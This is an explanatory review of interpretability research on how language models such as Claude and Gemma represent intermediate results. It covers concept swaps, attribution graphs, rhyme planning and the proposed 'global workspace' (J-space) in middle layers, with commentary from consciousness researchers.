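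Later layers can also compensate for a removed component without retrieving any information. Suppose an early attention head adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and a later head adds whatever is needed to bring that score up to 3. Normally the later head adds 0. If we remove the early head, the later head adds 3 and the score does not change, even though the early head normally supplies the whole score. If we remove the early head and also hold the later head's output at its normal value of 0, the score falls to 0, which reveals the early head's contribution.

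*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes how GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Certain attention heads copy "Mary" to the output. When the researchers disabled these heads, others that did not normally do the copying took over much of it.

Some compensation happens without a backup component. If an early head adds 5 to a score and a later component always cancels 40 per cent of what the head adds, the head's net contribution is 3. Removing the head also removes the cancellation, so the score drops by 3, not 5.

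A removal can also fail simply because it missed part of the information. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) studied a small network, not a language model, that solves Sudoku and other puzzles by repeatedly updating its states. Probes recovered properties such as broken Sudoku rules with about 90 per cent accuracy, but removing the probes' directions did no more harm than removing random ones. Disabling one of the network's two main states at every step, however, reduced the share of correctly filled Sudoku cells by 19.3 percentage points. The network clearly depends on that state, and the researchers think the information it needs there is spread over many directions.

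If removing information from a model's internal representations doesn't change its output, there are at least four possible explanations: the model did not use the information, the removal was incomplete, another token supplied the information again, or later components compensated. Researchers can narrow these down by checking whether probes still find the information in later layers, removing it at several tokens at once, and holding later components at their normal outputs. They can also replace the information instead of deleting it, as in the proposed swap of "spider" for "dog".

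## Changing an intermediate result to see whether the answer follows

Researchers can test whether a model uses an intermediate result by replacing it with another. If the model looks up the number of legs of whatever animal its state represents, replacing "spider" with "ant" in that state should change the answer from "8" to "6".

### How a swap works

Activation patching can make this kind of replacement by copying a state from one run into another, but it also copies everything else in the state. A state from a prompt about ants may also reflect that prompt's wording and length. Gurnee and colleagues therefore use a narrower method, the coordinate swap, which exchanges the amounts of two concepts in a state and leaves the rest unchanged. They represent the concepts with directions from the Jacobian lens, each of which makes the model more likely to say one token.

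Suppose a state h contains 3 units of the spider direction, 0.5 units of the ant direction, and a remainder r at right angles to both. The swap turns the first state below into the second:

h = 3v_spider + 0.5v_ant + r

h′ = 0.5v_spider + 3v_ant + r

The experimenter starts with only h and the two directions, and has to work out the amounts. Dot products are not enough, because the directions may overlap. If both have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.5, the dot product of h with the ant direction is 3 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, which is four times the true amount. The researchers instead put the two directions side by side in a matrix V and multiply h by its pseudoinverse, V⁺. This gives the pair of amounts that comes closest to reproducing h:

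c = V⁺h = (3, 0.5)

h′ = h + αV(σ(c) − c)

Here σ exchanges the two entries of c, so σ(c) − c is (−2.5, 2.5). The number α sets the strength of the change and is normally 1. When α is 2, the state ends up with −2 units of spider and 5.5 units of ant, so the change is no longer an exchange.

The researchers make the swap at every token and across a band of layers, then let the forward pass continue. This makes it harder for the model to recover "spider" from an unedited token, which is one way deletions fail.

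### From eight legs to six

In the spider prompt, the Jacobian lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changes the model's top answer from "8" to "6". This is the change we would expect if the model were looking up how many legs the animal has, so on this prompt it meets the working standard for reasoning.

The intermediate result can also be a decision rather than a fact about the world. In another of Gurnee and colleagues' prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads a series of choices between A and B that ends in A, and then reads that the last outcome made it happy or sad. It must decide whether to repeat the choice or switch. At the end of the prompt, the lens shows words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. When the researchers swapped these directions between the two versions, the model's choice flipped in both.

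The intermediate result can also be in a different language from the answer. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model gives the Chinese word for "big", but the lens also shows the English words "big" and "bigger". Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changes the answer to the Chinese word for "long".

These are chosen examples, so the researchers also tested 50 two-step factual prompts. For each, they replaced the true intermediate concept with a random one from the same category. They counted a swap as successful only if the answer implied by the new concept became the model's top prediction. This happened on 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A swap that only confused the model would seldom produce the one expected answer, so these rates are strong evidence that the models often use the intermediate concept.

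### Does the swapped direction already contain the answer?

A sceptic could object that the ant direction may include some of the direction for "6". Suppose each unit of the ant direction contains 0.4 units of "6", and each unit of the spider direction contains 0.4 units of "8". Subtracting 2.5 units of the spider direction and adding 2.5 units of the ant direction would then remove one unit of "8" and add one unit of "6". This could change the answer without the model looking up how many legs an ant has.

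Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping either the intermediate concepts ("spider" for "ant") or the answers ("8" for "6") at different ranges of layers. If the concept swap worked only by inserting the answer directly, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, the concept swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 per cent of the model's depth, as we would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then retrieves the number. Because this figure is a median, the concept swap could still have inserted the answer directly on some prompts.

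*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) found that, at the last token of a multi-step question, the results of later steps were often easier to decode than those of earlier ones, even in shallow layers. The paper suggests that models don't always work through such questions one step at a time, and that a model can recall a later fact without first making every earlier one explicit.

The two findings are compatible, because one is about what a probe can recover and the other is about when a change affects the output. A probe might recover "8" from an early layer simply because "legs" and "webs" appear together, while the final answer still depends mostly on "spider". But a model could also use both this direct association and the route through "spider". The association would then still support "8" after the swap, and on some prompts it might determine the answer.

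### How much of the state matters?

A successful swap doesn't show that the lens has found the directions that matter most, because another direction for the same concept might work equally well. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a second direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens. They averaged the model's states over prompts with different clues implying the concept and different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the concepts.

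They split each of these new directions into two parts. The first was the best approximation they could build by adding positive amounts of 25 lens directions, and the second was the remainder. They call the set of states that can be built this way from a few lens directions the J-space. The J-space part typically accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the new direction's variance.

On 90 two-step prompts, swapping only the J-space part produced the expected answer 61 per cent of the time, about the same as swapping the original lens directions (60 per cent). Swapping only the much larger remainder succeeded 28 per cent of the time, but it could have worked indirectly, by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space. When the researchers repeated this remainder swap while holding the concept's J-space amounts at their values from the unaltered run, it succeeded 6 per cent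 of the time.

A small part of the state therefore accounts for most of the effect on the answer. The rest may still help produce the J-space part, or be used in tasks that these prompts do not test.

### One concept in many operations

If "France" in a model's state works like a value that different operations can read, the same swap should change the answers to many questions. Gurnee and colleagues made the same replacement of "France" with "China" in the model's state for prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Separate associations between "France" and each answer would not explain this, because the swap contains no information about which question the prompt asks.

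The wider test covered countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four questions and four possible concepts, giving 12 ordered pairs to swap per question and 192 trials in all. The expected answer came first in 76 trials, or 40 per cent, but results varied widely by category. The swap succeeded in 42 of 48 trials for countries and none of 48 for number words. It succeeded in 34 of 96 for months and animals together, more often for months.

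When a swap failed, the model usually gave the original answer, but the expected one had often moved up the ranking. This suggests that the swap pushed the state in the right direction but not far enough. Doubling the swap's strength raised the total number of successes to 101, which supports this explanation. However, the doubled swap can leave a negative amount of "France" in the state, which may make it unlike any state the model normally produces.

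How strongly the original concept was present, measured by the cosine similarity between the unaltered state and the concept's lens direction, also predicted success. This similarity was highest for countries and lowest for number words. To explain the failure with numbers, the researchers suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or may represent them in different directions from those the lens assigns to number words.

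### Earlier work on two-step recall

In 2023, Press and colleagues described a "compositionality gap" in two-step questions, where models answer both single questions correctly but fail the question that combines them. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), later studies found that these failures varied between subjects and settings, which raised doubts about whether models could reliably reason in this way. In 2024, Biran and colleagues looked inside models and found that even when a model correctly retrieved the linking concept, such as "spider", its later layers often did not use it.

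The swap results are consistent with this history. Sonnet 4.5 answers nearly all of the 50 two-step prompts correctly without the swap, so the experiment shows how a model succeeds on questions it can already answer. An older or smaller model might represent "spider" at a similar point and still fail to retrieve how many legs it has. The swap also has a precedent, which Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. Li and colleagues had already used the logit lens to find the linking concept in middle layers, and redirected the answer by changing the state along the directions the lens gave.

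### Attribution graphs

A swap tests one proposed intermediate result. An attribution graph maps many possible ones for a single prompt, along with how they affect each other. Researchers first train a transcoder for each feedforward part, a second network that imitates the part's output. As Hanna and Ameisen explain in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), the transcoder turns the input h into a long list of feature activities z and then into an approximate output:

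z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

output ≈ W_dec z + b_dec

Training keeps most entries of z at zero, so only a few features are active on any text, and ideally each stands for one concept. For a given prompt, the researchers hold the attention weights and the rescaling of states fixed, so one feature's direct effect on another is its activity times a constant. If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 2, and each unit adds 0.5 to the input of an "Austin" feature, the edge between them has a weight of 1. The researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it promotes, then group similar features.

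In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes their graph for a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for saying a capital to produce "Austin". The team also tested its graphs by changing the model's internal values. When they replaced the values for "antonym" with those for "synonym" in a prompt asking for the opposite of "small", the model still operated on "small" but gave a synonym, "little", instead of "large".

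This is useful support for the swap results because transcoder features do not come from the Jacobian lens. Hanna and Ameisen also cite earlier work that found similar graphs for multi-step questions in Gemma-2 2B, a much smaller open model. But a transcoder only approximates the part it replaces, and because attention is held fixed, the graph cannot show why a head attends to one token instead of another. A graph is therefore best treated as a detailed hypothesis until interventions confirm it.

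### A calculation with two hidden results

The sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 is a stricter test than the two-step prompts, because the model has to use two intermediate results in the right order. Gurnee and colleagues used patching that does not depend on the Jacobian lens to check the order in which the lens had shown 21, 42 and 49 in Claude Opus 4.5. To replace 21 with another value v, they averaged the model's states over many prompts where the first result was v and subtracted the average over prompts where it was 21. They then added the difference to the state at a single layer.

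Replacing 21 produced the answer implied by v only when the replacement happened about 71 per cent of the way through the model. For 42, the effective depth was about 79 per cent, and for 49 it was the last few layers. The lens shows each number reaching the top at these same depths. Replacing 21 any later had no effect, presumably because the model had already used it.

The clearest evidence that later steps operate on these numbers comes from swapping the same value into different places. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing 42 with 63 made the model answer 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. If 63 merely pushed the model towards an associated answer, the answer should have been the same both times.

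The researchers also built an attribution graph from lens directions for this sum. In it, 42 receives input from 21 and from the word "doubled", which suggests that the model combines "times" and "2" into one operation. Swapping "doubled" for "tripled" produced 70, or 21 × 3 + 7. The result of the first addition, 21, appears in the graph already computed, and swapping the directions for 4 or 17 has almost no effect, so the model seems to do that addition in a part of its state that the lens does not reach. Most of the influence on the answer in this graph also passes through such parts.

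These results show that swaps can work on numbers the model has computed, although they failed on number words and operands supplied in the prompt. The model may represent a number from the prompt differently from one it has just calculated, but no experiment has yet compared the two directly.

### Abstract rules in the middle layers

In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for a pattern that stays the same when every word changes, which is more abstract than the particular values in arithmetic and factual recall. For example, "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" both follow the rule ABBA. They trained probes on one set of words to identify the rule from what each layer adds to the residual stream, then tested them on a second set with no words in common. The probes transferred best in the middle layers, where the visible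 word also became harder to identify.

This shows that the rule can be decoded in a form that does not depend on the words. To test whether the model needs such processing, Zhang and colleagues scored attention heads by how much their activity combined information from several heads or preserved it. In Gemma3-12B, removing the heads that scored highest for combining information reduced accuracy most, removing random heads reduced it less, and removing the heads that preserved information reduced it least. In the Qwen model that the researchers studied most closely, the combining heads were concentrated in the middle layers.

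The middle layers therefore matter for these tasks. But removing a head disrupts everything that head does, so unlike a swap test, this experiment doesn't show whether the model reasons with the rule itself. A swap test would replace ABBA with ABAB in the model's state and check whether the model continues the sequence by the new rule.

### When does a future word count as a plan?

An intermediate result can also concern text the model has not written yet. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyme. The model could complete the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team found features for "rabbit" active at the end of the first line, before the model had begun the second. Suppressing them led to lines such as "His hunger was a powerful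 habit", in which the words before the rhyme also changed.

Gurnee and colleagues obtained a similar result when Sonnet 4.5 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "night". The model was about to write "coming fight", but when they replaced "fight" with "light", it wrote "morning light". *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's blog post on the 2025 work, describes Claude as choosing the final word and then working out the sentence that leads to it. That is a reasonable description of these examples, but a few couplets from Claude models cannot show how common the process is.

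Hanna and Ameisen argue that a model's representation of a future word counts as a plan only if it meets two conditions. It must cause the model to produce that word (forward planning), and it must cause the model to write earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). Being able to decode the future word is not enough, because if a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6, its next numbers are predictable even though it isn't planning. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas". But it would write "is" whatever the capital was, so that representation would meet only the first condition.

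The researchers tested both conditions on Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. In the simplest task, the model completes "Someone who handles financial records is" and has to write "an" before "accountant". The largest model chose "an" correctly more than 80 per cent of the time, while the smallest always chose "a". Removing the features for the planned word made correct uses of "an" less likely, and multiplying their activity by five corrected many errors. These effects were much weaker when the researchers held the model's other features fixed, so the "accountant" feature works largely through other features that select the article, rather than by promoting "an" directly.

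The same models showed much less planning in couplets. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different one. The largest models then produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for ordinary rhymes, so the first condition held. To test the second, the researchers removed the last word of each line and had the steered model fill it in. Steering had changed the earlier words in the line, but the model was no more likely to produce the new rhyme after them than after the original words.

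Maar and colleagues reach a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference between a model's states for two rhyme families and added it to the state at a single token near the end of the first line. This changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. For example, steering Gemma2 9B towards "-ight" changed "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light". They also took second lines the models had written without steering, removed the last word, and asked the models to fill it in without seeing the first line. Every model chose the right rhyme family more often than chance.

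Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. Maar and colleagues tested whether a line makes its own rhyme more likely than chance, whereas Hanna and Ameisen tested whether steering prepares for a new rhyme better than the original words did. A model that prepares only slightly could pass the first test and fail the second. The place where the researchers steer also matters. Maar and colleagues used whichever layer and position worked best, and the positions they tried included the last word of the first line. Changing the state there might alter the sound that the model later retrieves when it produces the rhyme, even if the model made no plan in between.

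Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, distinguished these possibilities by separately patching the last word and the line break after it. In the largest models from three families, probes could predict the coming rhyme from the state at the line break. But in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, copying in that state from a couplet with another rhyme had almost no effect. Copying in the state at the last word changed the rhyme no matter which layer they chose, so these models seem to keep using the word itself.

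Gemma-3-27B was the only model in which the effective position moved from the last word to the line break, at around layer 30. Patching the line break at layer 33 produced the new rhyme 63 per cent of the time, though this estimate is uncertain because it comes from five pairs of prompts (95 per cent interval: 48 to 78 per cent). The researchers traced the move to five attention heads. Changing only the information that these heads carried from the last word to the line break produced the new rhyme 57 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that Gemma uses a stored rhyme, but it addresses only forward planning. The stored information could be the sound "-ight" rather than a chosen word, and the measure does not show whether the model chooses earlier words in the line to prepare for the rhyme.

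In stories too, being able to predict later events from a model's internal states doesn't show that the model planned them. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had four models write 2,000 stories and labelled each main event by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. Probes on the models' states predicted the types of at least the next four events better than base rates did. However, their clear advantage over predictors that had only the text so far was limited to the next event. Much of the apparent foresight could therefore be what any careful reader would expect from the text.

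Jung and colleagues also tried to change the stories by steering OLMo-3.1-32B along the probe's direction for events that change relationships. Such events became more or less common as intended, but only at high steering strengths, and the writing got somewhat worse. The same method did not work in Gemma-4-31B, whose states had given the best predictions of the four models. Even when steering produces more quarrels, this does not show that the model had been preparing for a particular quarrel several events ahead.

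### Why some swaps fail

Some swaps fail because the Jacobian lens has directions only for single tokens. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and tried to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven. Swapping the directions for "tch" and "beeth" did not work. Their template lens has directions for whole words, and swapping those changed the answer from "Russian" to "German". The two lenses differed on longer words in swaps across 112 pairs of concepts, as they had in readouts.

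The swap failed in Sonnet 4.5 on 30 per cent of the original 50 two-step prompts. Word length cannot explain these failures, because every intermediate concept in that set is a single token. The swap may have been too weak, the lens direction may have differed from the one the model uses, or the model may have reached its answer by another route. It may also have retrieved the answer before the layers where the swap began. On some tasks, a swap has no effect on the answer even when the concept is clearly present in the state, so a strong readout does not show which explanation is right.

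Researchers could narrow down these explanations by repeating each failed swap in three ways. If the swap works at double strength, that would suggest the first attempt was too weak. If it works with a direction averaged from the model's own states, that would point to an error in the lens, and if it works only in earlier layers, that would suggest the first swap came too late. Prompts where all three fail would be the best places to look for a direct association between the question and its answer.

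## The evidence for a shared workspace in the middle layers

When researchers replaced "France" with "China" in a model's internal state, its answers about the country's capital, language and continent all changed, so several operations can use the same intermediate result. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* makes the broader claim that Claude models can report on and reason flexibly with one small part of that state, while most of their processing bypasses it. The idea comes from a theory of human consciousness.

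### The theory and how it applies to a model

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) traces global workspace theory to Bernard Baars. In Baars's theory, the brain contains many specialised processors, such as those for vision and movement, which work in parallel and largely independently. A person becomes conscious of a piece of information when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to all the processors. The person can then talk about it, keep it in mind and use it in an unfamiliar task. The workspace holds little at once, so contents compete to enter. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop a version of the theory based on neurons, hold that information enters the workspace abruptly. About a quarter of a second after a stimulus strong enough to reach awareness,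 activity suddenly spreads across much of the brain and sustains itself, which they call ignition. A weaker stimulus causes only a local response that soon dies away.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar in the J-space. They had chosen its directions for their effect on what the model might say, and they tested whether the model could also call up J-space contents when instructed, reason with them, use them in many different operations, and perform routine tasks without them. Anthropic invited three responses to the results. Dehaene and Naccache wrote one. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, wrote another. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, wrote the third.

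### One swap, four kinds of task

Someone writing in Spanish has to choose Spanish words but doesn't need to keep thinking "this is Spanish". To test whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 similarly separates using a language from thinking about which language it is, Gurnee and colleagues gave it short passages whose language is obvious but never named. The model had to name the language, answer a question that depends on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switches languages. The researchers swapped the lens directions for "Spanish" and "French" at the tokens of the question.

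After the swap, the model identified the language as French. When asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and when asked for the currency before the euro, it gave the franc instead of the peseta. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. Across eight passages, the named language and the inferred answers changed to match the swapped-in language on nearly every trial, while the continuations and the detection of inserted sentences hardly changed.

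The lens showed the language's name about equally often in all four tasks, so the information was decodable in each, but the model used it in only some. The researchers swapped directions only at the question, so the model could still work out the language from the words of the passage in every task. It evidently did so when continuing the text, but not when naming the language.

The swap did more than push the model to say "French", because that would not explain "Victor Hugo" or "franc". A possibility that is harder to rule out is that the model has one representation for the concept of Spanish and another for writing in Spanish, as it might for many other skills. Such pairs of representations would explain this result without a single workspace that serves all flexible tasks.

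### A count that appears when a question needs it

In the Spanish example, the information was in the J-space even when the model did not use it from there. Other information appears in the J-space only in some tasks. When a model continues a passage with lines of about the same width, it must track how many characters it has written to break the next line in the right place. Sonnet 4.5 did this well, but no numbers appeared in the lens readouts.

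The researchers then asked the model for the length of a line. It answered 46, and numbers appeared in the readouts at 20 token positions. When they asked instead for the number's first letter, it answered "F", and numbers appeared at even more positions, although the model never wrote one. Swapping every number in the forties for its counterpart in the sixties changed the first answer to 65 and the second to "S", but did not change where the model broke its lines. Eleven passages showed the same pattern.

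The unchanged line breaks add little to the argument, because a swap cannot exchange numbers that are not in the J-space. The stronger evidence is that the numbers appeared only when a question called for them, even though the model must have been tracking the length in every case. A test of grammar gave a similar result. Before one passage, the researchers asked either for the next word or for its part of speech. When asked for the next word, the model correctly predicted an adjective, but "adjective" appeared in the readouts only when the model was asked for the part of speech.

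Gurnee and colleagues do not know what mechanism moves information into the J-space. This is a significant gap because, in global workspace theory, competition for entry is part of what makes something a workspace.

### Reporting a concept and holding it in mind

To test verbal report, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from one of 14 categories and then name it. Just before the model answered "soccer", the lens showed "Soccer", and swapping this for "Rugby" changed the answer. This result alone is unsurprising, given how the lens is built.

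A harder test used concept directions that did not come from the lens. To get each direction, the researchers averaged the model's state before it answered "Tell me about" a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. As with the two-step prompts, they split the result into a J-space part, built from 16 lens directions, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. Swapping it for another concept's J-space part brought the new concept into the model's top five outputs on 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the remainder and 88 per cent for swapping the original lens directions. When the researchers held the concept's J-space amounts at their usual values, swapping the remainder had no effect.

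These percentages compare changes of equal size. The J-space part has 6.5 per cent of the variance, so it is about a quarter as long as the whole vector (√0.065 ≈ 0.25). Giving both parts the same length therefore makes the J-space part nearly four times as strong, relative to the remainder, as it was originally. The test shows that a change within the J-space affects reports far more than an equal change outside it, but it does not measure how much each part contributes at its normal strength.

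The model can also report a concept that it isn't about to say. In one experiment, researchers told it that they might have implanted a thought and asked what it noticed. When they added the "lightning" direction at the tokens of this message, the model reported lightning, but not until the point in its reply where it named the thought.

The evidence that a model can control its J-space is more mixed. Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. It copied the sentence correctly, and "orange" appeared in the readouts. When it was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, the readouts showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". But mentioning a concept put it in the J-space almost as often as telling the model to focus on it. Telling the model not to think about the concept made little difference, though describing it as irrelevant reduced its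 presence considerably. Much of the apparent control may therefore come from the model having read the word.

Another experiment gives better evidence that instructions affect the J-space in particular. The researchers showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. The word "python" became much stronger in the lens. They also trained a probe to detect real Python code and removed the probe's J-space component. The instruction hardly changed this probe's reading, while real Python code changed it a great deal. The result was the same for three other properties, including verb tense. The model apparently adopted the imagined label without changing how it represented the code itself.

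### Removing the J-space across fourteen tasks

If flexible reasoning depends on the J-space, removing its contents should damage that reasoning and leave routine processing mostly intact. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by removing the ten most active lens directions from the state at every token, across a band of layers. They spared the directions for the unaltered model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation would not simply stop the model from saying its answer. They used three ablation strengths, which differed in how many layers they covered.

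The strongest ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions from almost perfect to nearly zero. On ordinary text, most predictions changed much less. Those that did change often depended on something the text implied but didn't state, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The altered model still wrote a plausible but more generic continuation.

The researchers then tested fourteen tasks. Ablation barely affected performance on five: answering multiple-choice questions, finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage, classifying sentiment, and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. On seven others, the ablated model did much worse than an intact Claude Haiku 4.5, which is a smaller model: decoding a Caesar cipher, completing analogies, summarising, answering trivia questions, two-step reasoning, translating, and writing sonnets. The remaining two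 used the same school maths problems, one with written reasoning and one without.

The researchers interpret this as a division between shallow tasks and those that require the model to infer something and build on it. But the two groups of tasks also differ in the kind of answer they need. In the five tasks where performance held up, the model chooses a label or copies words from the prompt. In the seven where it fell, the model has to produce words that are not in the prompt. The ablation spares likely next tokens, but it can still remove words that the model would use later in its answer. Trivia fits the researchers' interpretation least well. Trivia scores fell sharply, although *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the things that do not involve the J-space.

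The argument also risks being circular. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that "automatic" processing in a language model could be defined as processing that doesn't depend on the J-space. The claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would then be true by definition. It is informative only when researchers classify a task before testing it, as they could for continuing a Spanish passage. Gurnee and colleagues say they cannot yet predict the result for many practical tasks.

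### Why written reasoning protects arithmetic

Ablation hurt the model's performance on maths problems much less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer immediately. To answer (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 immediately, the model has to keep 21 and then 42 available in its middle layers, and the ablation removes many of the directions that could hold them.

If the model writes "21" first, it can read the number back from the text instead. The ablation probably helps too, because it spares numbers that the model is about to write. A model's dependence on its J-space therefore varies with the format of the answer, even for the same problem.

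### Where the band begins and ends

The J-space behaves this way only from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through Sonnet 4.5. To find these boundaries, Gurnee and colleagues compared the arrangement of lens directions in different layers. The layers fell into early, middle and late groups, and those within a group resembled each other more than they resembled layers in the other groups. At around 38 per cent of the way through, readouts also became concentrated on a few tokens, and the top token began to persist from one position in the text to the next. In the last few layers, readouts switched to the token the model would output next.

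The percentages make the boundaries look sharper than they are. The researchers sampled 25 evenly spaced layers, which exaggerates any jump between neighbouring samples, and they note that the transition is more gradual in some models. The band also overlaps with the stage, half to two-thirds of the way through the model, where other studies found that prediction starts to dominate. The lens's agreement with the next token was already rising slowly within the band.

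All these measurements come from the lens, so the apparent start of the workspace could simply be the point at which the lens begins to work. The researchers therefore ran a test that did not use it. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the blank with a mixture of the embeddings of two countries, A and B:

e(α) = (1 − α)e_B + αe_A

At each layer ℓ, they measured how far the resulting state h(α) lay along the line from the state for pure B to the state for pure A. This share can be written as

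s_ℓ(α) = (h_ℓ(α) − h_ℓ(0)) · (h_ℓ(1) − h_ℓ(0)) / |h_ℓ(1) − h_ℓ(0)|²

The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. A layer that passed on the mixture unchanged would give a share equal to α, and the early layers came close to this. From about 38 per cent of the way through the model, the share stayed near 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between them at some value of α. Even with the mixture that was most ambiguous on average, most individual sentences had a share near 0 or 1 in these layers.

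This resembles ignition, and it shows that something changes at around this depth even when the lens isn't used. But most of the sharpening happened between about 21 and 42 per cent of depth, so it began well before the proposed workspace. The part of the state outside the J-space also settled on one country, though somewhat later, so settling on one interpretation is not unique to the J-space.

Dehaene and Naccache had asked for a test of this kind after reading an early draft. They accept that the J-space quickly adopts one interpretation, but say that ignition has not yet been fully demonstrated. They suggest showing a model images at different levels of contrast, to see whether J-space contents switch on suddenly while activity in earlier layers rises steadily. They would also present an image exactly at the threshold, which the theory predicts should sometimes enter the workspace fully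 and sometimes not at all.

### How much the J-space holds

To estimate the workspace's capacity, Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt each state from lens directions, adding them until another one improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. The median was about 25 directions across the band. These accounted for less than 10 per cent of the variance in the states, beyond what random directions could explain.

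The J-space seems to hold something closer to a current topic than a list of separate items, so 25 directions need not mean 25 separate ideas. After the model had read only the word "shark", its readouts already included "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When it read a list of 80 words from one category, nearly all 80 had appeared in the readouts by the time it had read the first few. In lists of unrelated words, only about six appeared at once across the whole band, and one or two in any single layer. When a list changed from animals to colours, the animals disappeared from the readouts within a few words.

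Dehaene and Naccache compare this with human working memory, usually estimated at three or four items. They suggest that the contents of the J-space may be best understood as a single "state of mind". Related words inflate the count of directions, but Butlin and colleagues point out that the estimate could also be too low, because the lens misses concepts that have no single-token name.

A limited workspace should also make it hard to do two things at once. When the model had to hold two concepts while copying a sentence, the two appeared at the same token about as often as chance would predict. When it had to hold one concept and solve 3² − 2, the concept and the answer appeared at the same token much less often than expected. The answer also reached the top five readouts on 72 per cent of trials, down from 95 per cent when the calculation was the only task. This interference is much milder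 than the bottleneck the theory describes in people.

### Does the lens create the pattern it finds?

In global workspace theory, the workspace is distinctive because many processors receive its contents. Gurnee and colleagues looked for signs of this in the model's weights. The output of the next feedforward block was up to about ten times as large for a lens direction as for a random one. They also identified the 1 per cent of the band's attention heads that copied lens directions most strongly and faithfully. Disabling these heads reduced the rate at which the model reported an implanted thought from 54 to 9 per cent, while disabling random heads in the same layers did not reduce it. Disabling the copying heads changed the model's top next-token prediction at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for the random heads.

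Butlin and colleagues point out that the lens may partly explain this finding. Because it selects directions that strongly affect later output, we should expect those directions to have unusually large effects inside the model, even if each works in a different way. The researchers also compared features from a sparse autoencoder and found that those closest to the J-space were amplified the most. But they used the lens to decide which features were closest, so this comparison does not remove the problem.

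The objection has less force against the behavioural results. The way the lens is constructed does not guarantee that swapping "Spanish" for "French" will change the author but not the language the model writes in. The test with ambiguous countries and the patching of arithmetic results did not rely on lens directions. The lens probably exaggerates how distinctive its directions are in the weights, but it does not create all the differences between tasks.

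### A set, a stream or a workspace?

Butlin and colleagues distinguish three claims that the word "workspace" can cover. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and how its contents affect the rest of the model. The strongest is that the stream connects specialised modules and sends the same information to all of them, as global workspace theory describes.

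They consider the evidence for the weakest claim strong. The evidence for a stream is suggestive, because the J-space has a limited capacity, earlier results such as 21 lead to later ones such as 42, and some attention heads preferentially carry its contents. But the scores for these heads are averages, so each head might carry only a fragment of the J-space. Representations useful for arithmetic might also have little to do with those useful for creative writing, and reach later layers by different routes. In that case, the lens would have grouped representations that have little in common except a connection to words.

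In the full theory, the workspace broadcasts to separate modules. Gurnee and colleagues say they have not shown that the rest of the model consists of such modules, and without them it is unclear what broadcasting would mean. Butlin and colleagues do not object to the name "global workspace", but they expect the real structure, if there is one, to match the J-space only roughly. For example, a model might have one representation for dogs where its vocabulary has "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien". It might also have different representations for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on.

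### What happens without recurrence

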